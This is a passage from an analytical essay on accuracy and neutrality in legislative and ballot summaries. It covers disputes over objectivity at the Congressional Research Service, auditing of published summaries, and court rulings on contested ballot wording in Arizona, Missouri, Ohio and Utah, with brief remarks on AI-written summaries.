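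The hearing also revealed that CRS judged trial summaries by AI models on accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, as FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports. Completeness isn't on the list, although a reviewer might treat a missing provision as a failure of accuracy or relevance. CRS has given no figure for how often its own analysts' first drafts meet the same standards, so the models' scores have no human baseline.

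### Twelve analysts and 6,500 summaries

According to the same First Branch Forecast piece, twelve analysts write the summaries as of 2026. If a team of that size also wrote the 6,500 or so summaries of fiscal year 2024, each analyst averaged about 540, or more than two every working day.

The time per summary varies widely around that average. Some summaries are what CRS calls highly repeatable, such as those of bills that name post offices, and an analyst can presumably finish one in minutes. A bill of several hundred pages might take days. The analysts also classify bills, identify related ones and link the record of each bill's progress to the official report of debates. Even with the time saved on easy summaries, they can't have much time to leave a draft overnight and reread it.

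Having a second person check every summary would still be affordable. At 20 minutes each, checking 6,500 summaries would take about 2,170 hours, slightly more than one full-time employee works in a year. The actual time would depend on the long bills, because 20 minutes is barely enough to find the right section in one.

The present team can't keep up. Thousands of bills have no summary or get one late, according to First Branch Forecast. Donfried told the committee that CRS gives priority to bills that are going to the floor, and FedScoop reports that the backlog consists mostly of bills that never get there. This priority is reasonable for members who are about to vote, but, like Minnesota's rule about scheduled hearings, it gives influence to whoever sets the timetable. The majority party largely controls which bills reach the House floor, so the minority's bills will tend to wait longer,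 even if every analyst is fair. A reviewer would have to compare waiting times across hundreds of bills to see this, because it doesn't show in any single summary.

### Auditing what a service has published

A reviewer decides whether one draft is ready to publish, while an auditor samples published summaries to find out how often reviewers were wrong and whether the errors lean in one direction. Suppose an analyst writes that one party's bills "protect" people and the other's "regulate" businesses. Each verb may be defensible in its own summary, and a reviewer could reasonably pass them all, but the pattern becomes obvious once someone reads fifty of the summaries together.

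Xinmei Sun, a doctoral student who studies impartiality in parliamentary research services, has proposed audits of this kind for the British parliament. In her *Submission to the Modernisation Committee's Inquiry* of 16 December 2024, she says the services have detailed guidance but assume impartiality without defining it. She finds no clear line between evidence-based judgement and advice that would breach impartiality. She argues that researchers who are unsure where that line falls rely too heavily on quotations from opposing sides, and that their briefings can then describe a party quarrel instead of the issue. She notes that MPs have said they would benefit from more appraisal of the evidence.

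To remedy this, she proposes adding regular reviews, annual or otherwise, in which insiders or outsiders compare finished briefings with the service's own objectives and guidelines. She cites as a precedent the reviews that the BBC commissioned of its impartiality, through which researchers discovered that an attempt to change its practices had failed. The example supports her main point well, because an organisation can sincerely adopt a new rule and not notice that its output has stayed the same. Her submission contains no count of quotations to support her claim that there are too many, and an audit could supply one. Auditors would also need the clearer definition she asks for, because without it they could disagree about whether a firm conclusion in a briefing was a fault.

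In *Measuring the impartiality of UK parliamentary research services*, Sun (2025) begins to build a measure of impartiality, which she defines as presenting information without privileging a party or expressing personal opinions. She uses semantic frames to analyse a collection of Commons Library briefings on immigration from 1999 to 2024. A semantic frame is a familiar type of situation and the roles in it. For example, a sentence about migrants filling job vacancies evokes employment, with workers and employers, while one about migrants overstaying visas evokes rule-breaking. Both sentences may be true, but a briefing that nearly always used the second frame would give readers a particular picture of immigration.

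Software can label these frames automatically. In the first stage of the project, Sun compares the software's labels with human ones on a sample of sentences and looks for ways to improve the software with little hand-labelling. She also considers whether an analyst can learn more from frames than from single words. She then uses frequency counts and searches that show each term in context to examine how competing frames are distributed, how the briefings' writers treat sources from different parties, and where they openly evaluate something. Sun does not say in the abstract whether the briefings are impartial.

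Her definition is narrow enough to test, which is an advantage over a general promise of impartiality. But it would miss some problems, such as a briefing that privileges no party and expresses no opinion but leaves out the most important clause. The counts also need a standard of comparison. Briefings may cite the governing party more often because the government writes the policies they describe, and a 50–50 split between two frames isn't automatically fair. The 25-year period helps because it includes governments led by both main parties. If briefings treated Labour and Conservative ministers differently in similar circumstances, the imbalance would be harder to explain away.

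### Errors that nobody publishes

No legislative research service appears to publish an error rate for its summaries. The Congressional Research Service lists annual reports back to fiscal year 2009, but First Branch Forecast finds that they mostly show how busy the agency is. A count of the Commons Library's corrections would measure accuracy poorly because it would miss every error that nobody reports. Outsiders can comment on drafts of Colorado's ballot analyses, but that review takes place before publication.

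Outside scrutiny of CRS has focused on its management. The Library of Congress' Inspector General recommended more reliable data on the volume and timeliness of responses to Congress, more systematic customer feedback and an analysis of staff diversity, according to the Congressional Research Service. CRS's answers describe no outside check on whether its work was accurate or neutral. Sun notes reports that some services in other countries produce annual reviews of their activities and that parliamentary committees review others, but an annual review of activities can leave out mistakes.

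Satisfaction surveys can't establish whether summaries are accurate. In a 2020 Gallup survey for CRS, 95% of responding congressional staff were very or extremely satisfied with its shorter reports, which is a good sign that the reports are useful. But someone who read the summary with the reversed landlord exception would have been satisfied too, at least until a small landlord complained.

CRS managers have considered at least one more direct measure. They proposed performance standards for the law division that included ranges for the amount of written work and an expected number of rewrites for a senior attorney's draft. Some staff called the ranges quotas, and one worry was that they would lower quality. Managers replied that quality had remained consistently high in the year since they introduced the idea, but they gave no figures. A record of rewrites would have provided some evidence,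 although it would have covered only the problems that reviewers caught.

An audit can be small. Suppose a service picked 300 of the 6,500 summaries it wrote in a year at random, and someone who hadn't worked on them checked each against the bill. If six contained a serious error, the estimated error rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 4%, or roughly 60 to 280 faulty summaries that year. At half an hour each, the checks would take 150 hours, or about four weeks for one person. Finding a difference between the parties would require a larger sample, because each party's bills would make up only part of it and the difference might be small. A company whose model writes summaries could run the same audit, and should repeat it after each change to the model or its instructions, since the error rate may have changed.

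## Disputes over neutrality at the Congressional Research Service

Nobody publishes audits of CRS's fairness, so outsiders learn about its failures mainly from disputes that reach a newspaper, a court or a congressional hearing. These cases show in detail how a rule can go wrong, but not how often it does. In *Oversight of the Congressional Research Service* (2020), the Committee on House Administration's record of a 2019 hearing, then director Mary Mazanec said CRS had about 9,000 general reports and similar products. A dispute over any of them stays private unless someone complains in public or leaks a document, so the known cases aren't a representative sample.

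The cases described here arose from reports, a seminar and what analysts said or wrote outside work, not from bill summaries. But the central question in all of them is whether a nonpartisan expert may say that one side is right, and that question also affects summaries.

That question is older than CRS. At a 1945 hearing, Ernest Griffith, the head of its predecessor, told Congress that the service's new specialists would write studies without recommendations. According to *Statement by Louis Fisher* (2019), a senior Library of Congress official replied that the specialists would give expert opinions, as a physician does in a diagnosis. Griffith then agreed that a specialist could state an opinion and give reasons for it.

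CRS guidelines from 1996 also left room for conclusions. The guidelines, quoted by the staff union CREA in *Outside Writing, Lecturing Activities by CRS Staff* (2004), told analysts to consider reasonable arguments on all sides, with their strengths and weaknesses where appropriate, and warned against "bias by omission". An analyst who weighs arguments this way will sometimes find that one is weak.

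### The 2004 memorandum

Louis Fisher, a specialist in the separation of powers, had worked at CRS since 1970. In 2003 he published an academic article that criticised both Congress and the president over the decision to go to war in Iraq. A *Washington Post* columnist drew on it for a column headlined "Congress's Cop-out on War". Henry Hyde, the Republican who chaired the House committee responsible for the war resolution, wrote to the newspaper in protest. By Fisher's account, Hyde's staff told him that they objected to the column, not his article. CRS managers called him in anyway, and a legal adviser to CRS director Daniel Mulhollan told him that he had violated the agency's policy of "neutrality". Fisher answered that he had never heard of such a policy in his 33 years there.

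On 23 January 2004, Mulhollan admonished Fisher in a memo and issued a statement to all staff about outside activities. Critics remember this statement as the neutrality memorandum, but the word "neutrality" doesn't appear in the edited version CRS later used, *Outside Speaking and Writing* (2004). Under that version, staff who speak or write about controversial matters must make clear that the views are their own. They should "err on the side of caution", especially on subjects they cover for Congress, and CRS strongly encourages them to submit drafts for review. CRS's stated concern is that members of Congress will stop trusting an analyst who seems "so set in their personal views" that the work can't be objective.

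CRS may have edited the word out, or managers may have gone further in conversation than in writing. Analysts soon took the statement as guidance for their official work too. The Federation of American Scientists' *More Turmoil at the Congressional Research Service* (2006) reports that on 31 January, Fisher warned Mulhollan that an emphasis on "neutrality, balance, and even-handedness" left little room for expert analysis. A library catalogue's description of *CRS Standards for Analysis* (2004) contrasts the new instruction with earlier guidance to take a position when necessary.

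The union replied in May, pointing out that CRS considered recognition by outside experts when deciding promotions, so discouraging outside writing penalised something the agency rewarded. It also argued that reaching a conclusion by accepted methods is a sign of objectivity. Fisher said in his statement that lawyers in the Library of Congress had told him he had a right to publish his professional views. CRS kept the policy and was still reviewing it in 2008.

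### Fisher and Davis speak in public

Fisher was soon in trouble again, after a reporter interviewed him about his CRS report *National Security Whistleblowers* (2005). He said in Government Executive's *Report finds government whistleblowers lack adequate protections* (2006) that Congress and the courts had deferred too much to the executive branch since 2001, and that people could "do really awful things inside agencies" without consequences. Three days later, his supervisor, Robert Dilger, wrote in a memo to him that readers would now think his work "cannot be presumed to be balanced", according to a *Wall Street Journal* story reproduced in History News Network's *Expert on Congress's Power Claims He Was Muzzled for Faulting Bush*. Fisher called the memo "offensive" and asked for a new supervisor. Senior officials said they were only protecting the agency's reputation for objectivity.

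First Branch Forecast adds that a committee chair had complained and that Mulhollan apparently told Fisher to apologise to his division manager or lose his job. In March 2006 the Library of Congress moved Fisher to its Law Library. There, by his own account, his new manager wanted him to keep taking positions, and he testified to congressional committees eleven more times. His experience suggests that Congress will still use an expert whose opinions are known, though it is only one case and Fisher was unusually eminent.

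Reviewers would probably have cut the remark about "really awful things" from a CRS report. The same article also supported much of the point more calmly, with an advocacy group's count in which only two of 30 whistleblowers had won before the federal board that hears their cases.

In a January 2006 memorandum, CRS analysts found it unlikely that Congress had authorised the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance program. Pete Hoekstra, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, complained that CRS's work on the subject was not "free of partisan or other bias", as the Federation of American Scientists reported. CRS did not rescind the work, and Richard Grimmett, a former CRS specialist, later testified that colleagues considered it exemplary. So in 2006, at least, an analyst could reach a controversial conclusion in reviewed work but risked punishment for giving an opinion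 in an interview. In 2007, Mulhollan ordered staff to report every on-the-record media contact to a supervisor within 24 hours, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CRS Director Moves to Restrict Analysts' Media Contacts*.

In 2009 the agency went further when Mulhollan fired Morris Davis, the head of a CRS division and a former military prosecutor at Guantánamo Bay. Davis had written a *Wall Street Journal* article, as a private citizen, criticising the Obama administration's policy on trying detainees. The Library's general counsel, Elizabeth Pugh, defended the decision, saying that staff must avoid conduct that would undermine "the appearance of objectivity and non-partisanship". Davis sued with help from the American Civil Liberties Union, and the case was still before a federal judge in mid-2013, when Grimmett filed his declaration in support.

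Fisher had criticised policy under a Republican president and Davis under a Democratic one, so management wasn't simply protecting one party. Management also had a stronger argument against Davis than against Fisher, since doubts about a division chief can spread to reports that other people wrote. But Pugh's standard concerned appearances, which depend partly on who chooses to take offence. Grimmett said that complaints about CRS work in his time nearly always came from people whose political views the work didn't support.

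### The tax report that CRS withdrew

The 2012 dispute is the most useful for someone who writes summaries, because both versions of the text survive. *Taxes and the Economy* (Hungerford, 2012) was published seven weeks before a presidential election in which tax rates were a major issue. It compared the top US tax rates since 1945 with saving, investment, productivity and economic growth. The top rate on ordinary income had fallen from 94% to 35%. Hungerford found no conclusive evidence of a clear relationship between that fall and growth, but the lower rates appeared to accompany a rising concentration of income at the top.

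CRS issued the report to Congress on 14 September. Emails in Roll Call's *Emails Reveal GOP Concerns About Withdrawn CRS Tax Rate Report* (2012) show that Jon Lieber, an aide to Senate Republican leader Mitch McConnell, told CRS that the report's methods were unsound and that "a retraction should be considered". A senior CRS employee then wrote to a colleague, "Now they are asking for the report to come down." CRS withdrew it on 28 September, against the advice of its top economics specialists, according to a *New York Times* account relayed by UPI (2012). McConnell's spokesman denied that anyone had demanded the withdrawal. Mazanec, by then the director, wrote that CRS had never withdrawn a report "solely at the direction of a member", which leaves open how much the pressure influenced the decision.

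In December Hungerford's updated version came out with the same main finding and some revealing changes of wording.

| September | December | What the change did |
|---|---|---|
| "the very rich" | "the highest income taxpayers" | Removed a loaded phrase at little cost |
| "the tax rate on millionaires" | "the tax rate on high-income taxpayers" | Sounded calmer but was vaguer about who would pay |
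| "attempts to clarify" | "attempts to explore" | Promised less |
| "There is not conclusive evidence" | "This analysis finds no conclusive evidence" | Limited the claim to one study |
| "substantial evidence" that taxes have little effect on how much people work | "Some of the evidence", with a note on economists who find larger effects | Added a competing view |

Most of these are good edits that a reviewer could have made before publication. The change from "millionaires" is less successful, since replacing a contested term with a broader one can make a text less faithful. "Millionaires" can mean people with a million dollars in wealth, while the proposal concerned households making over $1 million a year, a definition that appears only in a footnote. "Households with income over $1 million" would have been neutral and exact.

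The updated version also included a new methods section and a warning that correlation doesn't establish cause. These made it sound more cautious, but its conclusion was firmer in one respect. Hungerford now called it "reasonable to assume" that changing the tax rate for a small group at the top would have a negligible effect on growth. He noted that letting the top rates return to their earlier levels would raise a projected $49 billion, or 0.3% of the economy's output. The September report had found no clear association, but its summary didn't predict how a change in rates would affect growth.

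Neither version settled the economic argument. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, said the new version made no changes that would redeem the original, and the economist Jason Taylor also criticised it in *Marginal tax rates and U.S. growth*. The Economic Policy Institute's *GOP senators to Congressional Research Service* defended the first version as mostly confirming other economists' findings. A comparison over 65 years is weak evidence about cause, however it is worded, because growth in the 1950s had many sources besides tax rates.

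Both parties claimed victory, according to Roll Call's *Both Sides Claim Victory in CRS Revision of Tax Report* (2012). A spokeswoman for Senator Orrin Hatch praised CRS for hearing Republican concerns. Chris Van Hollen, a senior House Democrat, said CRS experts had put "a stake in the heart" of the Republican argument, which went far beyond what Hungerford had shown. The Federation of American Scientists' *Some Comments on the "Withdrawal" of a CRS Report* argued that CRS should have left the report in place, revised it where the critics had a point and explained itself where they didn't. That would have been better, because withdrawing the report first made even the sensible edits look like concessions.

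### The 2018 letter and the 2019 testimony

In 2017 Alexandra Wyatt, a CRS attorney, departed from her approved script at a seminar and described both the scientific consensus on the risks of climate change and the opposition that denies it. The front office later sent her a memo strongly condemning this, E&E News reports. On 12 January 2018, she and several other current and former analysts wrote to Mazanec and the Librarian of Congress. They argued that on some controversial topics CRS had become "a neutral compiler of facts and opinions" that did little to assess their credibility (Federation of American Scientists, *Does CRS Need to "Recalibrate Its Objectivity"?*, 2018).

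Climate change was one of the signatories' main examples. Wyatt thought CRS researchers did a "good job" of dismissing claims that human activity isn't the main cause of warming, and the letter called some of the agency's work on the subject "superb". But she complained that CRS understated the scale of the risks and avoided discussing the influence of misinformation. The signatories also thought avoiding conclusions could itself make CRS look biased.

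A CRS spokesman replied that the agency makes expert judgements about the likely consequences of policies but doesn't advocate for any policy. Wyatt said that someone gave her a copy of the existing objectivity policy and that she heard nothing more from the leadership.

The union's president, Susan Thaul, took up the argument at the 2019 hearing. In written testimony that First Branch Forecast quotes, she said that authors had seen managers give in to fear that members would object, and now "scale back analytically ambitious products on their own". She added that some reviewers told analysts to report only what others had said. At the hearing, she said that a manager had allowed her to describe a program but not to discuss other ways to organise it, because that was "too controversial".

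Self-censorship is hard to measure because it leaves no rejected draft. Thaul gave no count of the affected reports, and a union has its own disputes with management. Still, her example is specific and concerns the kind of alternative that CRS was expected to analyse under the 1970 Act.

Mazanec told the committee that the standard was objectivity, not neutrality. "What we strive for is objectivity," she said. Analysts should be analytical, in her view, but shouldn't make recommendations or tell members which policy is best. Thaul agreed that reports should contain no personal opinions, but the two disagreed about whether managers applied the standard as Mazanec described it. One member at the hearing, Barry Loudermilk, had asked his staff about CRS. They were mostly very positive, but said that some analysts let opinions slip into conversations, though not into reports.

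Fisher told the same committee that the neutrality policy had driven many top analysts away. The number of senior specialists had fallen from 18 in 1988 to two in 2019. But CRS had last chosen one by open competition in 1989, well before the memorandum, so the policy can't explain the whole decline.

### A dispute about one phrase

In 2016 the Library of Congress, to which CRS belongs, announced that it would replace the catalogue heading "Illegal aliens" with "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration". House Republicans objected, arguing that headings should follow the language of federal law, and the Library kept the old heading. In November 2021 it announced that it would replace the heading with "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration".

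This dispute was only about vocabulary, since the books were the same under either heading, so better evidence couldn't have resolved it. Following the law's wording is a defensible rule, and so is avoiding a label that many of the people it describes find insulting. The 2021 choice was a partial compromise that applied "illegal" to the act and no longer to the person. A cataloguer has to pick one heading, but someone summarising a bill can often avoid the choice by stating the legal category exactly, for example "people who entered the country without inspection".

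### Conclusions without recommendations

Kevin Kosar, a former CRS analyst who signed the 2018 letter, summarizes the critics' case in the R Street Institute's *The struggle between objectivity vs. neutrality continues at the Congressional Research Service*. A neutral analyst writes "On the one hand X, on the other hand Y", while an objective one writes what the facts and analysis indicate. An analyst who is neutral in Kosar's sense can't draw a conclusion even when one of the two claims is false, so readers have no way to tell which one is true.

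Managers had reasons for caution. CRS has to serve "every Member and committee" (Mazanec, 2019, *Statement of Mary B. Mazanec*), and members who distrust an analyst may stop asking for help. The 2012 emails contain some evidence of this. Hatch's chief economist wrote that the senator was "not entirely comfortable" relying on CRS for tax and economic analysis. Congress had also cut back its own experts before. In the 1990s it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on science, and cut its auditors' budget by 25%, according to Kosar. First Branch Forecast reports that CRS lost more than a fifth of its staff.

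Kosar thinks managers exaggerated the danger, since CRS survived those years and a few angry legislators can't destroy it. But he was judging in hindsight, and a director who had watched Congress close a sister agency could reasonably have been more worried. The Federation of American Scientists' piece on Davis and Grimmett raised a harder objection, that Congress may not want independent judgements on its most divisive questions. A research service can't fix that by rewriting its style guide, and a company that sells summaries to both parties could face the same pressure.

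A rule against taking sides would have prevented some of the faults in these cases. It would have ruled out the phrase "the very rich", and it would keep an analyst's remarks about "really awful things" out of a report and stop an analyst from telling members how to vote. It would not have fixed weak statistical methods, and it could easily have worsened the omissions Wyatt complained of, because leaving out an awkward fact is an easy way to avoid seeming partisan.

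The harm would be greatest where the source itself settles the question. Suppose opponents of the invented landlord bill say that it shortens the notice period for every tenant, and its supporters deny this. A writer who must never take a side might produce:

> Opponents say the bill would shorten notice for all tenants. Supporters say some tenants would keep the present period.

This is false balance, because the supporters are right that subsection (b) keeps the 30-day period for tenants of small landlords. The writer should say so and cite the subsection. Doing this takes no position on whether the bill is a good idea.

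Mazanec's distinction between analysis and recommendation is therefore a better starting point for a model's instructions than "be neutral" or "don't take sides". Under it, a model could state what the text does and correct a claim that the text contradicts, but would not say whether the bill should pass. The distinction is less clear when an analyst concludes that a bill is unconstitutional, since few members of Congress would treat that as neutral information. Fisher reached such conclusions for decades, with his managers' approval until 2003. A short summary seldom needs to include such a conclusion. When it does, it should name the court or expert who reached it and mention any serious disagreement.

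## Court rulings on contested ballot summaries

CRS managers mostly settled disputes about neutrality in private, but disputes about ballot summaries leave a much better record. When a state asks voters to approve a law or constitutional amendment, the ballot or an official pamphlet usually carries a short description of the measure. The law requires this description to be fair, or at least not misleading. Opponents can sue over it, and judges must then give written reasons for accepting or rejecting particular words.

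Like the CRS disputes, these rulings can't show how often summaries go wrong, since people tend to sue over the worst summaries and the most divisive subjects. The judges also decided what a reasonable voter would understand without testing real voters. But the judges had to say exactly which words were at fault and why, which no legislative research service does in public.

### Who writes ballot summaries

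Colorado's constitution requires the legislature's nonpartisan research staff to prepare a ballot information booklet with a "fair and impartial analysis" of each statewide measure, including the major arguments for and against it. The staff circulate drafts, and anyone may send comments for them to consider. A committee of legislators reviews the result but needs a two-thirds vote to change it, so a narrow majority can't rewrite the analysis.

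In Arizona, staff also write the draft, but the Legislative Council, a committee of legislators, can amend it by a simple majority. Ohio has a Ballot Board made up of the secretary of state and four others, no more than two of them from the same party. In Missouri, the legislature can write the summary of a measure it sends to voters, while the secretary of state, an elected politician, summarises citizens' proposals.

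Utah stopped having legislative staff write its ballot summaries shortly before its case began. Until 2024, the legislature's general counsel wrote the ballot titles for constitutional amendments, and nonpartisan staff wrote an "impartial analysis" for the voter pamphlet. Justice Hagen recounts in *League of Women Voters of Utah v. Utah State Legislature* (2024) that legislators then gave both jobs to the president of the Senate and the speaker of the House and dropped the requirement that the analysis be impartial.

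### "Unborn human being" in Arizona

In 2024 the group Arizona for Abortion Access proposed a constitutional right to abortion. Existing law let a physician perform an abortion after 15 weeks only in a medical emergency. The council's staff described this limit first and wrote that it depended on the probable age of the "unborn human being". They then described the initiative in its own terms, including "fetal viability". The group asked the council to replace "unborn human being" with "fetus". A majority of the council refused, and the group sued.

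The trial judge in Maricopa County Superior Court ruled for the group, finding the phrase "packed with emotional and partisan meaning" and ordering the council to choose a neutral term. In August 2024 the Arizona Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to two. Justice King (2025) later explained the majority's reasons in *Arizona for Abortion Access v. Montenegro*.

Arizona law requires an "impartial analysis", and since 1994 the court has taken this to rule out misleading amplification, omission or fallacy, as well as language "tinged with partisan coloring". But judges check only for "substantial compliance", meaning that reasonable people could think the council had met the requirement. King held that it had. The existing statute used "unborn human being" four times, and the council had copied the exact terms of the statute and the initiative without adding adjectives of its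 own. Dictionaries define a human fetus as an unborn human, and the council is required by law to avoid technical terms. The two sides had also agreed in court that supporters of abortion rights generally say "fetus", so switching to that word would have favoured them. King also saw no workable standard for judges to decide when a word was too emotional for voters to read.

Chief Justice Timmer, one of the two dissenters, answered that legislators may put partisan language in a statute, but the council must still describe the statute impartially. If copying the statute's language were enough, she argued, the council could write "sweet, innocent baby" whenever the legislature had done so. Justice Montgomery, who voted with the majority, accepted that consequence and wrote that accurately quoting even this phrase wouldn't by itself make an analysis partial. King denied adopting an automatic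 rule in favour of statutory language, but Timmer could see no other basis for the decision.

Timmer's argument is more convincing. The council used the phrase in its own sentence without quotation marks, so voters couldn't tell that the legislature had chosen it. House Speaker Ben Toma had told the council that both terms were partial and that using both was a fair balance. The court had rejected that theory in an earlier case because combining two slanted parts doesn't make a text impartial.

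### Two abortion measures in Missouri

In 2023 Missouri's secretary of state, Jay Ashcroft, had to summarise six versions of a proposed amendment on reproductive rights. He wrote that they would allow "dangerous, unregulated, and unrestricted abortions, from conception to live birth". In *Fitz-James v. Ashcroft*, the state's Court of Appeals found this unfair, mainly because it was untrue. Every version allowed some regulation, and five of them let legislators restrict or ban abortion late in pregnancy, with exceptions for the patient's life and health. Judge Sutton's review of that ruling in *Fitz-James v. Hoskins* (2025) adds that the judges called both "right to life" and "right to choose" partisan phrases that would make a summary unfair. They also rejected "partial birth abortion", which has no fixed definition.

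The trial judge had already written replacements, such as "remove Missouri's ban on abortion" and "allow regulation of reproductive health care". According to the League of Women Voters' *Fitz-James v. Ashcroft*, Ashcroft complained that the judge should have made only minimal edits. The appeal judges kept most of the new wording. The courts did not side with every challenger. A separate panel upheld the state auditor's summary of the measure's cost, which two lawmakers and an anti-abortion activist had challenged, the St. Joseph Post (2023) reports.

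Voters approved an amendment protecting reproductive freedom in November 2024. The next year, legislators proposed to repeal it and to allow abortion only for medical emergencies, for fetal anomalies, and, up to twelve weeks, for rape and incest. The new measure would also ban gender transition procedures for minors. The legislature's summary had six points, including "Ensure women's safety during abortions", but none mentioned the repeal. After a trial judge objected, the new secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, added the repeal as the fourth of five points. He first worded it as "Amend Article I, section 36" and then as "Repeal Article I, section 36, approved in 2024".

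The trial judge accepted that version, but Sutton and two colleagues found it unfair in December 2025. They went through it almost phrase by phrase:

- Voters wouldn't know what "Article I, section 36" was, so the summary had to describe it in plain words.
- "Allow abortions for medical emergencies, fetal anomalies, rape, and incest" made a restriction sound like new access, because the constitution already protected abortion until viability. It also left out the twelve-week limit.
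- "Guarantee women's medical care" promised too much. The measure only stopped the state from interfering with access to care.
- "Ensure women's safety" described a hope. The measure let legislators pass safety laws but didn't itself make anyone safer.
- "Sex-change procedures" suggested a narrower ban than the measure's own term, "gender transition".
- The repeal was the purpose of the measure, so it had to come first.

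The judges then wrote their own version for the November 2026 ballot, within the fifty words (not counting articles) allowed for this measure. It opens with the repeal of the "voter-approved Amendment providing reproductive healthcare rights, including abortion through fetal viability". This is far clearer than any of the earlier attempts, and it shows that a short summary can include an important limit.

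The judges' summary still has two small faults. The measure allows abortion after rape or incest "no later than twelve weeks", but the judges wrote "under twelve-weeks' gestation", which excludes an abortion at exactly twelve weeks. They also wrote "Allow legislation regulating abortion", although the constitution already allows legislators to regulate abortion after viability. This is a mild case of the mistake they had just corrected. Reviewers who rewrite a summary should have someone check the new text as carefully as the old one.

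### "Required to gerrymander" in Ohio

Gerrymandering is drawing electoral districts for political advantage. In 2024 the group Citizens Not Politicians proposed that a commission of 15 citizens, instead of elected officials, should draw Ohio's districts. Where possible, the share of districts favouring each major party would have to be within three percentage points of its share of recent statewide votes. If a party had 55% of the vote, for example, between 52% and 58% of the districts would have to favour it. The proposed amendment described this as a way to "ban partisan gerrymandering".

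The Republican-controlled Ballot Board voted three to two to tell voters that the commission would be "required to gerrymander the boundaries of state legislative and congressional districts". The group sued, but the Ohio Supreme Court ruled against it on this point, four to three, in *State ex rel. Citizens Not Politicians v. Ohio Ballot Bd.* (2024). The court's three Democrats dissented, according to the Athens County Independent.

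Ohio's constitution lets judges reject ballot language only if it would "mislead, deceive, or defraud the voters". The majority drew on dictionaries and US Supreme Court opinions to define "gerrymander" broadly as drawing boundaries to give an identifiable group an advantage at the expense of neutral criteria such as compactness. Federal justices had used the term "bipartisan gerrymander" for a plan that aimed to match seats to votes. Since the commission would have to put proportionality ahead of compact districts and intact communities, the majority found the word "gerrymander" accurate.

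Justice Brunner replied in dissent that gerrymandering means a dominant party's abuse of power to entrench itself, and that matching seats to votes does the opposite. She also found the ballot text inconsistent. An earlier paragraph warned that the amendment would repeal "constitutional protections against gerrymandering", but those existing rules also tell map-makers to try to match seats to votes. If matching seats to votes is gerrymandering, the existing rules hardly protect against it. The majority pointed out that the existing rules require only an attempt, which ranks below other criteria. This difference is real, but it doesn't help a voter who sees "gerrymandering" twice and has no reason to suspect a specialised meaning. The wording "required to draw districts so that each party's share of seats closely matches its share of votes" would have been more exact and much harder to dispute.

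The judges did order two corrections. The board had written that citizens could challenge a plan in court only over the "proportionality standard", but the amendment also allowed challenges on two other grounds. The board had also told voters that the amendment would "limit the right of Ohio citizens to freely express their opinions" to the commission. This was literally true, because the amendment banned private lobbying of commissioners, but the board left out that the amendment also required at least ten public hearings and an online portal for comments. The court had previously allowed a summary to omit public hearings, but here the board had raised the subject of public input and included only the unfavorable part.

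### "Clarifying" in Utah

In July 2024, Utah's supreme court held that legislators need a compelling reason to undermine an initiative that voters passed to reform their government. Legislators responded by calling a special session in August and proposing Amendment D, which would let them change or repeal any initiative. The legislature's two presiding officers wrote the ballot title, which asked whether to "strengthen the initiative process" by banning foreign influence and by "Clarifying the voters and legislative bodies' ability to amend laws".

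The justices unanimously found this misleading. Republicans had appointed all five, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Amendment D ballot language would have misled voters, Utah Supreme Court says* (2024). Utah's constitution requires only that an amendment "be submitted" to voters and has no express rule about fair summaries. Hagen reasoned that voters haven't been asked about an amendment if its ballot title would mislead a reasonable person about what they are voting for. She agreed with the legislature that courts "should not split hairs" and needn't ask whether a better title was possible.

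The title failed even this lenient test. It didn't mention that legislators would gain the power to override voters' reforms. The word "clarifying" presented a change as an explanation, as the heading "Clarification" did in H.R. 1078, the federal bill on eviction notices. The amendment had no effect on voters' ability to amend laws. According to the title, a new statute would "establish" requirements for legislators to respect an initiative's intent, but voters would lose stronger constitutional protection for government reforms and get a weaker rule that legislators could repeal at any time.

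The word "strengthen" was a subtler problem. Hagen accepted that a ban on foreign influence might strengthen the initiative process. But the word was in the opening line, so it applied to both items in the list, and it was false for the second. Anyone who splits a summary into single claims should therefore attach the opening line to each item. Otherwise they would check "prohibiting foreign influence" and "clarifying the ability to amend laws" without checking the claim that both strengthen the process.

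The legislature argued that voters could find the full text on government websites, at polling places and in newspaper advertisements. Hagen distinguished vague wording from false wording. In a 1946 case, the court had accepted a county ballot that offered just "Fence Yes" and "Fence No", because fencing was the only question and the county had published the proposal. Other sources can explain an unclear ballot, but voters shouldn't have to check whether the ballot is true. By the same reasoning, an AI product can't excuse a false summary by reminding users to read the original.

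By then the ballots were going to print, so the amendment stayed on them, but officials didn't count the votes. The court's other reason for blocking the count was that the legislature hadn't published the amendment in newspapers for two months, as the constitution requires.

### The faults that judges found

The faults fall into five main types, though one phrase can have several. The table includes three earlier Arizona cases that King reviews.

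| Fault | Example | What was wrong | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Ohio, 2024: citizens could sue only over the "proportionality standard" | The amendment allowed two other grounds | The measure |
| False statement about what is new | Arizona, 1994: an amendment would "allow" people to control lawsuits | They already had that power | The measure and existing law |
| Material omission | Missouri, 2025: abortion after rape or incest, with no time limit | The measure set a limit of twelve weeks | A search of the measure for anything missing |
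| Argumentative wording | Arizona, 2000: cities already had "extensive" powers over development | The adjective implied that the initiative was unnecessary | A reader alert to both sides' arguments |
| Misleading order or emphasis | Arizona, 2013: repeated references to a "tax increase" in the opening paragraph | The new tax would only replace an expiring one of the same size | The whole summary, read in order, and existing law |

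False claims of novelty deserve more attention than they usually get. They appear in the Arizona, Missouri and Utah rulings and are easy to write by accident. Someone who reads only the measure will see that it "allows" or "requires" something and will naturally report that as its effect, even if existing law already does the same. Checking each claim against the measure alone will not catch the error, and a language model given only the bill is likely to make it too.

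The types also overlap. In the Arizona tax case, "tax increase" was argumentative largely because the council had left out the expiring tax. Mentioning it would have removed much of the slant without changing the phrase. A reviewer who finds a sentence slanted should therefore check for a missing fact before looking for a milder word.

### Lenient and strict standards

One of the four summaries of the invented landlord bill accurately said that it "strips renters of 20 of the 30 days' warning they now get". Whether a court would allow that wording depends on the legal standard it applies. The wording would probably survive in Ohio, where the majority held that ballot language isn't improper persuasion if it is factually accurate and concerns a subject in the measure. It might survive in Utah too, since a reasonable voter would still know what the bill does. Missouri bars language that is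 intentionally argumentative or likely to create prejudice, so "strips" would probably fail there. It should also fail Arizona's test for partisan colouring, unless the judges were deferential.

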